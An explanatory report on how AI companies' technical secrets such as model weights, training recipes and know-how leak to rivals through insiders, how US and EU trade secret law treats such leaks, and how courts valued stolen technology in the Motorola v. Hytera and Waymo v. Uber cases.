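# How AI technical secrets leak to competitors through insiders, what they are worth, and how they are guarded

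## What AI companies keep secret, how it leaves, and when the law protects it

An AI company's technical secrets are the unpublished facts about how it designs, trains and runs its models. Some are stored in very large files on guarded servers. Others, such as a few settings or the knowledge that an expensive experiment failed, are small enough for the people who ran the experiment to remember. An insider is anyone with authorised access to this information, including employees, contractors, suppliers and departing staff. AI companies compete hard for the same engineers, so insiders often change employers, and what they know may move with them through theft, by accident or lawfully. In the United States, the main legal tool for distinguishing these cases is trade secret law, which protects valuable information only as long as its owner keeps it secret.

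### The kinds of secret

Writers on AI security usually divide AI secrets into model weights and methods, meaning everything else. Weights are the numbers that a model has learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this distinction in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, separating the finished model, "a large file on a computer", from the technical breakthroughs needed to build it. Describing the court cases requires finer categories. A model's architecture is its components, their sizes and how they connect. The training recipe is the data mixture, settings, order of steps and methods. The other categories are source code, hardware designs and know-how, the practical knowledge that people carry in memory.

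| Kind of secret | Typical size | Remember or copy? | What a rival still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes | Copy | Chips and software to run the model |
| Architecture | A diagram or a few pages | Remember | Data, computing power, a training recipe |
| Training recipe | One sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Remember the ideas, copy the full pipeline | Data, computing power, engineers |
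| Source code | Up to millions of lines | Copy | Engineers to adapt it to other machines |
| Chip and data-centre designs | Thousands of pages | Copy | Manufacturers, capital, years of building |
| Know-how | No fixed size | Remember | A project of its own to apply it to |

Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Sending that much data over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours. That gives a security team some time to notice, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, takes advantage of this by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A thief who gets the whole file has a working product, because running the model requires no further research. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* listing names a commercially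 sold Dell server with Nvidia chips as a compatible machine. The thief can also learn part of the method by studying the model's architecture.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, is the fullest study of how techniques and design know-how leak. It found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to guard. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. The mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of $100 million secrets that come to a few lines of code. He gave no calculation for that round figure.

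A training recipe usually exists in code, in internal documents and in developers' memories, so securing any one of these leaves the others exposed. A stolen recipe also benefits a thief less directly than a stolen model would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained from then on. Only a thief with enough computing power, data and engineering talent can benefit this way, though one without them might sell the method to someone who has them. The gains can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, roughly a threefold reduction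 each year.

Know-how includes knowing what doesn't work. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders give the example of discovering that scaling up a certain kind of reinforcement learning would not by itself bring massive gains. They think OpenAI's staff knew this well before outsiders did. A rival that learns of such a failure can drop a doomed project without leaving any sign of it in its products.

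The same two writers doubt that AI companies hold very much "secret sauce". They point out that models with published weights are not far behind closed ones, despite less computing power and worse data. They concede that this evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers of open models have probably relied a good deal on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which brings their models closer to the closed ones in performance even if their methods still lag. The writers were also asking what inside information would be worth to a safety researcher, and a competitor may well value it more.

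### How insiders pass it on

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI and security to compile 44 ways an outsider could obtain a company's methods. They took 38 from earlier RAND work on stolen weights and added six that matter especially for methods. Five of the six involve someone seeing, hearing or remembering something: former employees, conversations designed to draw a person out, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. The experts worried most about people, ahead of hacking. These are judgments from a small sample, but the reasoning is easy to follow, since a person can remember a method and describe it to someone else, while a model's weights are too large to pass on that way.

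Most leaks that reach court involve copied files. An employee uploads documents to a personal cloud account, or keeps code on a laptop after resigning, and the transfer leaves a log entry that the company can use as evidence. Conversations leave no such entry, so lawsuits probably overrepresent copying. Files also spread without any plan to steal them, as when researchers keep local copies of notebooks, paste results into chat channels or leave abandoned versions of code in shared storage. A newer risk is that an AI coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may reproduce a restricted technique for an employee who has no permission to see it.

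Employees can take secrets to a new job without copying anything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that former employees may not even recognise that something they know is proprietary. An engineer who has spent three years making large training runs stable will use the methods that worked on the next run, and may never consider which of them are general skills and which are the former employer's secrets.

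Secrets can leak in job interviews, before the engineer has even resigned. The candidate has to prove experience, the interviewer asks how the candidate's team solved a hard problem, and a full answer may include the solution. Employees who leave to start a company face similar pressure when they pitch to investors, who want to know why this team can build what others cannot. Intelligence officers use the word "elicitation" for conversation arranged to draw out information unnoticed, and an interviewer can get the same result without intending it.

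Information also leaks between friends. Buck writes of getting "great gossip about one AI company" from friends at another, and says that researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be leaks of important proprietary information. He adds that the people he knows through AI safety mostly tell him only what their employers would approve of. His account is first-hand, but it is one well-connected person's experience and can't show how often such leaks reach a competitor who uses them. Conferences and the dinners around them give strangers the same opportunity to talk, and the research culture has long valued openness.

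Contractors and suppliers learn confidential information about AI developers through their work. A firm that writes training examples or rates a model's answers learns which skills the developer wants its model to gain next. A chip supplier or builder learns about the size and layout of a data centre before the public does. Each of these firms has its own staff and security, and often other customers in the same industry.

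A leak to the press reaches every rival at once, whatever the source intended. Unlike a private disclosure, it can also end the information's legal protection, because information that has become generally known is no longer a trade secret. Companies sometimes make their own secrets public by accident. In 2026, for example, Anthropic exposed a draft blog post about an unreleased model and, within days, code from its programming tool Claude Code.

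In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recording device found behind a television in an executive conference room. They allege that he hid it inside toilet paper to capture confidential talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, he had no authority to enter the room. OpenAI says that nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. By mid-October no plea had been reported, and the released material contained no allegation of motive or foreign direction and no account of what the device had recorded. The charge is unlawful interception of speech, which carries a maximum of five years in prison and does not require proof that any trade secret left the company.

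### Theft, carelessness and lawful job changes

The legal consequences of leaking the same secret can differ greatly depending on which of these routes it takes. Suppose the secret is the settings that keep a large training run from collapsing. An engineer who photographs the settings to sell them has committed theft. One who blurts them out at a conference dinner has been careless and may have broken a confidentiality agreement, but lacks the intent that the criminal statutes require. A third engineer, who joins a competitor with a good general sense of why training runs collapse but takes no files and discloses no settings, has changed jobs lawfully, even if the competitor hired the engineer for that experience.

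Even when a secret gets out through carelessness, a company that receives it can be liable for using it if the company knows or has reason to know that the person who passed it on was breaking a duty of confidence. Repeated carelessness also weakens the owner's case, since the owner has to show reasonable efforts to keep the information secret.

California, home to many of the leading AI companies, protects lawful job changes more strongly than most states. It refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. It also rejects the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, under which a court can intervene when a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that secrets are bound to come out. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, traces the rejection to *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, a 2002 decision. The court reasoned that the doctrine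 would turn an ordinary employment contract into a ban on competing. In California, then, knowing a secret is not misappropriation, even if the former employee is likely to use it later.

### What counts as a trade secret in US law

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. The owner must prove that it held a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm. The secret must also relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, a condition AI companies easily meet. How courts put a dollar value on the harm is contested.

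The U.S. Code defines a trade secret as nearly any form of business, scientific or technical information, "whether tangible or intangible", that has economic value because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The definition can therefore cover a method that nobody has written down. The commentary to the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C. § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, explains that prosecutors can meet the secrecy requirement by proving that the owner took reasonable measures, without proving that the secret was never disclosed to anyone. For an AI company, these measures might include access limits, confidentiality agreements and exit interviews.

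Congress has since changed the statute's test for secrecy from whether "the public" knows the information to whether other people who could profit from it do. This makes the definition narrower for AI. Hardly anyone in the general public could explain how to schedule a training run, but the people who could profit from knowing how work at rival laboratories. Buck and Anders report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them. Two or three companies that discover the same thing separately can each hold it as a secret, but none of them can once competent people across the field know it.

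A person misappropriates a secret if they acquire it by improper means, or disclose or use it without consent, when they know or should know that it came from a theft or a breach of duty. Improper means include bribery, deception, espionage and persuading someone to break a confidence. Independent discovery is lawful, and so is reverse engineering, in which someone obtains a product legitimately and works out how it was made. The owner also has to prove that the particular defendant misappropriated the secret. Proving that a secret shaped a trained model is hard because little of what went into the model is visible from outside.

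No published decision has settled whether distilling a competitor's model counts as reverse engineering. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* cites *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a bot had collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that collecting quotes on that scale could be improper even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. The paper also gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who leaves a leading laboratory knowing which questions draw out its model's distinctive abilities most efficiently, and who then runs a new employer's distillation effort. The questioning method might be the old employer's trade secret even if every question were permissible.

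### What does not qualify, and why companies still choose secrecy

Anyone can use published methods, as well as whatever a competent engineer could readily work out from papers, products and openly available models. A particular combination of public ingredients may still qualify as a trade secret if the combination itself is valuable and unknown. This matters for data mixtures and training recipes whose individual steps are mostly familiar.

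An employee's general skill and experience belong to the employee. Knowing how to diagnose a failing training run is a skill, but the exact settings that fixed one run may be a secret, and much of what lies between is disputed. Courts handle these disputes partly by requiring the owner to say what the secret is. Beck Reed Riden cites the legal scholar John Villasenor's view that a company can't say it is unsure how its algorithm works and simply claim whatever the algorithm does as a trade secret. The firm adds that AI companies tend to claim too much. A claim to a named procedure in a dated document has a better chance than a claim to "our training methods", which risks dismissal.

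Patents would avoid some of these arguments, because a patent publicly defines what the inventor owns and binds even people who discover the same thing independently. But the applicant has to describe the invention well enough for others to carry it out, and rivals can read that description anywhere in the world, including in countries where the patent has no force. US courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematical formulas as such, and much of AI training is close to mathematics. Even a valid patent on a training method is hard to enforce when the infringement happens inside a competitor's data centre. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cite this thin protection and the fierce competition for engineers as reasons companies turn to trade secret suits.

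Trade secret protection has no registration fee and can last indefinitely, but it doesn't stop a rival from using the same method if the rival finds it honestly. The law firm Steptoe therefore recommends secrecy backed by technical controls for what stays inside the company, patents where possible for functions that outsiders can observe, and contracts to cover both.

### The two federal crimes

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes that cover similar conduct but require different intent. Trade secret theft, under section 1832, requires the thief to intend the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and to intend or know that the owner will be injured. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, a body it controls or its agent. It does not require injury to the owner. The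 Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* lists the maximum penalties.

| | Trade secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Prison | 10 years | 15 years |
| Fine for an individual | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss |
| Fine for an organisation | $5 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss | $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss |

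In each case, the maximum fine is the highest of those listed. Attempts and conspiracies are also crimes, so prosecutors may charge someone whose plan failed. Under the U.S. Code, economic espionage also includes receiving or buying a secret knowing it was stolen.

The foreign-government requirement is an obstacle for prosecutors. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of espionage and seven of theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft convictions stand. Prosecutors had tied the thefts to two Chinese companies, but linking a company to a foreign government requires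 separate evidence.

### The European comparison

The EU Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 defines a trade secret in almost the same way, as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has a holder who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Independent discovery and reverse engineering are lawful in Europe too, although a contract may restrict reverse engineering. The Directive states that it gives no ground for limiting employees' use of experience and skills honestly acquired in the normal course of their work. In the United States, this protection for employees comes mostly from court decisions and state law. The Directive also contains exceptions for journalism and for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

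The EU's Trade Secrets Directive creates no crimes, and each member state decides whether to make trade secret theft a criminal offense. European developers may also face more pressure to disclose their secrets. Steptoe warns that the EU is increasingly seeking transparency from makers of generative AI, and that they should prepare for possibly having to reveal proprietary aspects of their systems.

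## Motorola and Hytera: how courts priced a stolen communications technology

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lists the kinds of loss and gain that a court may count, but the amounts depend on evidence. *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera*, a dispute over two-way radios, produced a great deal of it in a trial that lasted three and a half months. By the time the case reached the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, Hytera had stopped denying the theft and was arguing only about money. Judge Hamilton, who wrote the appeals opinion, called this the "most startling fact" of the case (Hamilton (2024), in *Motorola Sols., Inc. v. Hytera Commc'ns Corp*). Hytera's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to take the case, reprints that opinion and the findings of the trial judge, Charles Norgle, which explain how he reached each figure.

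### What Hytera lacked, took and sold

Motorola Solutions, based in Illinois, and Hytera, based in Shenzhen, are the two main competitors in the world market for two-way radios. Governments and public-safety services buy the professional models at premium prices. In 2004 the US communications regulator announced rules requiring radios to move from analogue to digital, and Hytera wanted a digital product ready before the rules took effect.

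In June 2007 Hytera's chief executive, Chen Qingzhou, approached G.S. Kok, an engineer at Motorola in Malaysia. Kok moved to Hytera in return for 600,000 shares, later worth about $2.5 million. About two weeks after he started, in early 2008, he wrote to Chen that he was surprised there was no prototype after three years of work, and that the team needed experts from Motorola's offices in Penang and Chengdu. He helped Hytera hire two more of Motorola's Malaysian engineers, Y.T. Kok and Sam Chia. For a time Y.T. Kok secretly worked for both companies. In June 2008 he downloaded more than a hundred Motorola documents after Hytera made specific requests about problems with its own radio. Y.T. Kok and Chia took more than 10,000 technical documents in all, including the source code for Motorola's radio.

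Hytera told the Supreme Court that it learned of the thefts only when Motorola sued in 2017. It also said that Motorola had suspected Kok's team from the beginning and had waited to sue until Hytera became its main rival. But the Seventh Circuit wrote that Chen had directly solicited Motorola's employees to steal.

Motorola's technical expert, Dr Rangan, testified that before the engineers arrived, Hytera's radio had no overall software architecture. He said its protocol stack, the sequence of operations that radios follow to communicate, was so incomplete that emergency calls didn't work. Hytera had not shown that its device could communicate with another maker's radio, and its code was so tangled that fixing one part tended to break others. Rangan was Motorola's witness, but Y.T. Kok had told Hytera much the same in July 2008, when he described its software in a presentation as a "monolithic,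 spaghetti system".

Hytera abandoned that work and put segments of Motorola's code directly into its products. Minor programming errors in Motorola's code appeared in the same places in Hytera's. Between 2010 and 2014, Hytera launched a line of radios that worked just like Motorola's. By June 2019, the line and its accessories had brought in about $787 million.

### The measures of value

Under the Act, the owner of a stolen secret can recover either everything the taker earned from the theft, or the owner's own losses plus any gain to the taker that those losses do not already cover, whichever is larger. A court may instead award a reasonable royalty. It may also add exemplary damages to punish the taker if the taker acted wilfully and maliciously. The Act took effect on 11 May 2016, so Motorola could claim damages under it only from that date. Its claim ran to June 2019 and covered about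 three of the nine years in which Hytera had been selling the radios.

To recover lost profits, Motorola had to show a reasonable probability that it would have made sales that went to Hytera, and how much it would have earned on them. The lost sales were easier to prove because the market had two main sellers, and a customer who did not buy from one would often have bought from the other. Norgle put the lost profits at $86.2 million.

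Unjust enrichment is what the taker gained. Motorola's damages expert, Mr Malackowski, started with Hytera's revenue and subtracted the costs that rise with each extra radio, such as manufacturing and patent royalties. That left a worldwide profit of $272 million since 2010, of which Hytera had earned $135.8 million after the Act took effect. He did not subtract Hytera's spending on research, and Hytera's economist, Dr Aron, said this inflated the result by $79.6 million. Norgle did not believe Hytera's records, so he sided with Malackowski. Midway through the trial, Hytera had produced new research figures that were supposed to be a subset of the old ones, but some were larger than the originals.

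The research that Hytera didn't have to do is also a form of enrichment. Motorola's engineers estimated how many staff-months each of the 21 stolen secrets had taken to develop. Malackowski kept only the seven that did not overlap, which ranged from 65 staff-months for connectivity to 9,468 for the main source code and came to about 18,433 in total. He then multiplied that total by two different monthly costs per engineer:

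- 18,433 staff-months × $6,391 = $117.8 million, the cost to Motorola of developing the secrets
- 18,433 staff-months × $3,992 = $73.6 million, the cost that Hytera avoided

The lower rate is what Motorola paid engineers in Chengdu, which Malackowski used to estimate Hytera's costs in China. Hytera had spent $12.6 million on research before its first launch. Aron worked from 7,920 staff-months at $1,638 each, which comes to about $13 million. Another Hytera expert said Hytera could have rewritten three of the copied code libraries in 1.7 to 6.4 months. Norgle rejected both estimates as not credible and adopted the $73.6 million. Even that figure depends on Hytera working at Motorola's pace, and Rangan doubted that Hytera could have done the work in any commercially reasonable time.

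A reasonable royalty is roughly what a willing buyer would have paid for a licence. The jury did not consider one for Hytera's past sales, but Norgle set one for future sales. In December 2020 he refused to ban Hytera's radios permanently, reasoning that continuing payments could compensate Motorola, and he later set those payments at 100 percent of Hytera's profits on the infringing products from July 2019. No ordinary licensee would accept that rate, because it leaves no profit. Hytera then delayed paying, and the Seventh Circuit told the district court to reconsider a permanent ban.

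The Act caps exemplary damages at twice the compensation. The jury awarded the maximum, and Norgle kept the two-to-one ratio. His successor's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) repeats his description of the misappropriation as "willful and malicious". Hytera argued on appeal that the amount was unconstitutional, citing *Epic Systems v. Tata*, where the Seventh Circuit had limited exemplary damages to the amount of compensation, $140 million. The judges distinguished that case partly because Wisconsin's general cap had governed the award, whereas Congress had set the two-to-one limit specifically for trade secret theft. They also found Hytera's conduct worse. Tata had used Epic's documents mainly to compare the two companies' software and had failed to win the customer it wanted, while Hytera had built and sold a product line that competed with Motorola's.

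### How the award shrank

| Stage | Trade secret compensation | Exemplary damages | Copyright | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jury, February 2020 | $209.4 million | $418.8 million | $136.3 million | $764.6 million |
| District court, January 2021 | $135.8 million | $271.6 million | $136.3 million | $543.7 million |
| Seventh Circuit, July 2024 | $135.8 million | $271.6 million | To be recalculated | $407.4 million plus copyright |

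The jury had awarded both Hytera's profits and the research costs it avoided. After the trial, Norgle accepted Hytera's argument that taking away a wrongdoer's gains is a matter for the judge, which made the jury's figures advisory. He also agreed that the jury had counted the same benefit twice. If Hytera had paid for the research, its profits would have been that much smaller, so the $135.8 million already included the saving. Removing the $73.6 million in avoided research costs also removed twice that amount in exemplary damages, which reduced the award by about $221 million in total.

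Avoided research costs can still be added to the owner's lost profits, because the sales Motorola lost and the research Hytera skipped are separate. The two amounts totaled $159.8 million. The Seventh Circuit held that Motorola was entitled to this larger sum, but Motorola had not appealed to claim the extra $24 million.

Hytera wanted credit for its own contributions, including the first such radio with a colour screen, a model safe to use near explosives, and its dealer network. The appeals judges agreed that Norgle should have considered whether some of the profits came from these. But his mistake did not change the trade secret award, because the alternative calculation of lost profits plus avoided costs came to more than $135.8 million. Courts do not reduce those two amounts to credit a defendant's own contributions.

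The copyright damages covered Hytera's profits between 2010 and May 2016. The Seventh Circuit limited them to profits from sales in the United States and expected them to fall by perhaps a factor of ten. In February 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Hytera's appeal (docket *No. 24-725*, 2025).

Collecting the money has been slow. In October 2025 Motorola said that Hytera still owed $371.7 million, according to Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al*. In December 2026 Hytera told its shareholders in a Chinese stock exchange notice, 海能达's *关于重大诉讼的进展公告* (2026), that the latest order requires it to pay $90.5 million in cash by 27 January 2027 and to hand over related assets. The order enforces the existing debt and does not put a new value on the secrets. Hytera said it had paid $322.25 million by the end of November.

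### Sales outside the United States

The engineers took the files in Malaysia, and Hytera made most of its sales outside the United States. Hundreds of millions of dollars therefore depended on whether American law applied to those sales.

Motorola could not recover Hytera's foreign profits under copyright law. A copyright owner can recover such profits only if an infringement in the United States led to them. Motorola argued that the engineers had copied code from its main server in Illinois. But it also kept copies of the code on servers abroad, including one in Malaysia, and its own expert admitted that there was no evidence of downloads from the Illinois server.

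Trade secret law reached Hytera's foreign sales. Section 1837 of the federal criminal code extends the trade secret chapter to conduct abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. Hytera had promoted its radios at American trade shows, and the Seventh Circuit held that marketing a product built on a stolen secret counts as using the secret. Once Motorola had proved this use in the United States, it could recover the profits the theft had produced anywhere in the world, without showing that a trade show had led to any particular foreign sale.

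Hytera objected that Congress wrote section 1837 in 1996 for criminal cases, twenty years before it allowed private lawsuits, and that "offense" means a crime. It also argued that US patent, copyright and trademark law do not apply abroad. The judges replied that the section covers the whole chapter, and that Congress had added the right to sue to that chapter without narrowing the section. *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2024) expresses surprise at how easily the court reached this result and describes it as hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which did not settle the point, and other appeals courts may still disagree.

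In April 2024 the American district court also barred Hytera from selling two-way radios anywhere in the world until it obeyed orders concerning a parallel lawsuit in Shenzhen. An appeals court soon suspended the ban, as Critical Comms' *Sanctions on Hytera halted by appeals court* reports.

### The guilty plea and the fine

Federal prosecutors charged Hytera and seven of its employees in 2021, and in January 2025 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The plea agreement capped the fine at $60 million. The Justice Department had calculated a range of $453.78 million to $907.56 million under the sentencing guidelines, according to Critical Comms' *Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal tech from Motorola*.

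In March 2026 Judge John Tharp fined Hytera $50 million, less than the research cost it had avoided, and put it on probation for five years. He found that Motorola had lost $214 million in profits, according to *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Illinois, 2026). That is about two and a half times Norgle's figure, perhaps largely because Norgle counted only three years, while prosecutors said that Hytera had competed using the stolen technology through 2020. Tharp refused the government's request for more than $290 million in restitution because Hytera's payments in the civil case offset what it owed, according to *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets* (Bott, 2026). G.S. Kok pleaded guilty in 2022 and was still awaiting sentence in March 2026, when the other six employees were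 wanted on arrest warrants.

### Do AI secrets have the same value?

The radio secrets were worth so much because they had taken more than 1,500 years of engineers' time to develop, and a few people could copy them in months. Hytera could then sell the results worldwide. Many buyers were governments, which have reasons besides price to care who builds their communications. The US government has also pursued other Chinese makers of communications equipment. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, according to *HUAWEI found guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets in the US* (Sharma, 2026). AI secrets have many of these features, though some only in part.

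Malackowski multiplied engineers' time by their pay, a calculation that would leave out much of the cost of developing an AI method. AI researchers also use large amounts of computing power on experiments, many of which fail, and an expert would have to decide how much of the computing bill belongs to a particular secret. Dario Amodei's round figure of $100 million for a secret of a few lines of code is close to the $117.8 million Motorola spent developing all 21 stolen secrets, which was only part of its research spending on the radios. In court, an AI company would have to support such a figure with staff records and computing bills.

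Model weights are the AI secret most like Motorola's source code, which Hytera could put straight into its products. The avoided cost of a stolen training recipe would include the research behind it, but the thief would still have to pay for the data and the training run.

Damages based on avoided costs could also cover knowledge of what does not work. The $140 million of compensation in *Epic Systems* was for research that Tata had avoided, even though Epic lost no business. The stolen documents had given Tata a free chance to find out whether improving its own product would be profitable. An AI company that learns of a rival's failed experiment gets a similar benefit. The federal appeals court in New York is stricter and allows avoided costs only where the theft has harmed the owner beyond its lost profits, for example by destroying the secret's value. An AI company might recover little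 there if only one rival has learned its method and the company can still use it.

AI companies can sell worldwide even more easily than radio makers, since customers use most models over the internet. Under the Seventh Circuit's reading of section 1837, a developer that trained a model abroad with a stolen recipe and promoted it at an American conference could owe its worldwide profits from the theft. But a company that loses money, or that publishes its weights for anyone to download, may have no profits to surrender. The secret's owner would also find it harder than Motorola did to prove lost sales, because a customer who leaves one AI company has several others to choose from.

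Even a profitable AI company could argue that little of its profit came from the secret it took. Norgle found that none of Hytera's radios would work without Motorola's code. An AI model trained without one particular technique, however, would usually still work, though it might be less capable or cost more to train. The company would therefore have a much stronger case than Hytera for keeping the profits that came from its own data, engineers and computing power.

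Governments buy AI models as well as radios, and US officials have used export lists to restrict both fields. The secrets therefore have a strategic value that civil damages mostly leave out. Damages under the Defend Trade Secrets Act are based on what the companies lost or gained, so a secret that helped a foreign army but earned nothing for whoever took it could lead to a small award.

The comparison with AI is weakest on how long a secret stays valuable. Hytera asked Norgle to limit its liability to the profits of 2010 to 2014, arguing that the theft had only given it a head start because it could have developed most of the secrets itself in under four years. He refused because Hytera still had no comparable radio of its own more than a decade after the theft. AI methods go out of date much faster, and competing laboratories often find the same ones independently. A defendant that could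 show it would have found a method itself within six months would have a good argument for limiting damages to those six months.

Copying is also much harder to see in an AI model. Motorola could point to its own programming mistakes in Hytera's code. Training code does not end up inside the finished model, so an expert examining the model would find no copied lines. The proof would more likely be in the other company's code archives, experiment records and messages, which the owner of the secret can usually see only after persuading a judge to order their release. Motorola also relied on evidence from inside Hytera. One of the engineers had tried to erase a hard drive containing Motorola's source code, and Hytera says it recovered the drive and handed over the contents. The Seventh Circuit also found that Hytera had deleted stolen documents instead of handing them over.

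Courts also have to decide whether later products still use the stolen secrets. Hytera redesigned its radios, but in August 2025 the district court found that the new H-Series still used Motorola's secrets, according to Critical Comms' *Hytera continues to use Motorola's trade secrets, court finds* (2025). When Hytera appealed, the judges seemed unsure whether the 2022 royalty order covered the redesigned models, as Law360's *7th Circ. Questions Contempt On Hytera Radio Redesign* reports. This would be harder with AI. A company might build one model with a stolen training recipe, train the next partly on the first one's answers, and delete the recipe. The second model could still benefit from the theft, even though nobody used a stolen file to build it.

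## Waymo, Uber and Anthony Levandowski: one set of files, several prices

When Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber in 2017, it had strong evidence that an engineer had taken its files but, unlike Motorola, much weaker evidence that its rival had used them. The companies settled before a jury could decide, so no court valued the secrets. The affair still produced several dollar figures, ranging from $95,000 to about $680 million.

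### The downloads and the start-up

Anthony Levandowski joined Google in 2007 and became an engineering manager on its car project, then known as Chauffeur, in 2011. The project was developing its own LiDAR, a sensor that uses laser beams to map a car's surroundings. Judge William Alsup (2017) described what followed in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*. In the summer of 2015, Levandowski told a colleague that Uber would be interested in buying the team behind the LiDAR. On 11 December he installed the software needed to reach the project's password-protected design archive and downloaded more than 14,000 files, totalling 9.7 gigabytes. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system. In January he exported six more documents and told the colleague that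 he planned to "replicate" the LiDAR technology at a new company.

He formed that company, Ottomotto (usually called Otto), on 15 January 2016 and resigned from Google without notice twelve days later. In August Uber bought Otto for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving work.

Google investigated only after other employees had left to join Levandowski, and a forensic engineer found the downloads around October 2016. In December a circuit-board supplier accidentally sent a Waymo employee an email about Otto and Uber. The email included drawings of an Uber board that Waymo thought closely resembled its own. Waymo sued two months later.

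### What Waymo had to show about Uber

Waymo sued Uber and the two Otto companies but not Levandowski, so it had to prove that Uber itself had misappropriated the secrets, not just that he had taken the files. That depended on what Uber knew and whether it had acquired or used the secrets.

Alsup found strong evidence that Uber knew about the files. Two days after Levandowski resigned, Uber's internal emails already mentioned a joint defence agreement "in anticipation of litigation". It was harder to show that Uber had used the secrets. Searches of Uber's servers turned up none of the 14,000 files, but Alsup pointed out that Levandowski could have consulted them on his own devices, and that such misuse might be "virtually untraceable". Levandowski refused to answer most questions, citing his constitutional right against self-incrimination. Uber left him out of its account of how it had developed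 its LiDAR independently, although it had hired him to lead the work.

Waymo's best evidence was that Uber's LiDAR, called Fuji, shared some specific features with Waymo's in the way its lasers were arranged on circuit boards. An Uber engineer testified that one of the shared details had hardly mattered even in Waymo's design and "was easy to type". Alsup did not find this credible, but he also thought Waymo had claimed far too much. Its list of 121 trade secrets included one so broad that he called it "nothing more than Optics 101". Waymo's patent claims failed as well, partly because its expert had predicted a lens design that Fuji turned out not to have.

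In May 2017 Alsup ordered Uber to remove Levandowski from LiDAR work, do everything in its power to have the files returned, and account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any of their contents. He let Uber continue developing Fuji. By early 2018 Waymo had cut its list of alleged secrets to eight. Alsup warned Waymo not to equate the downloaded files with the alleged secrets, since a file might contain no secrets (*Omnibus Order on Extent to Which Accusations re Uber's Litigation Misconduct*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018).

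### What the pre-purchase investigation found

Much of what Uber knew came from an investigation it had paid for. In February 2016, Uber and Otto signed preliminary terms requiring a forensics firm, Stroz Friedberg, to examine Otto employees who had come from Google. According to Magistrate Judge Jacqueline Corley (2017) in *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, Uber would cover these recruits against claims over past "Bad Acts", including trade secret theft, if the deal went ahead and they had disclosed the acts to Stroz. This gave them a reason to be honest, but it also meant that someone who admitted a theft would not have to pay for it. Once Uber signed the purchase agreement, it could no longer use an earlier theft as grounds to back out. Its lawyers received interview notes and early findings in April, and Uber signed within days.

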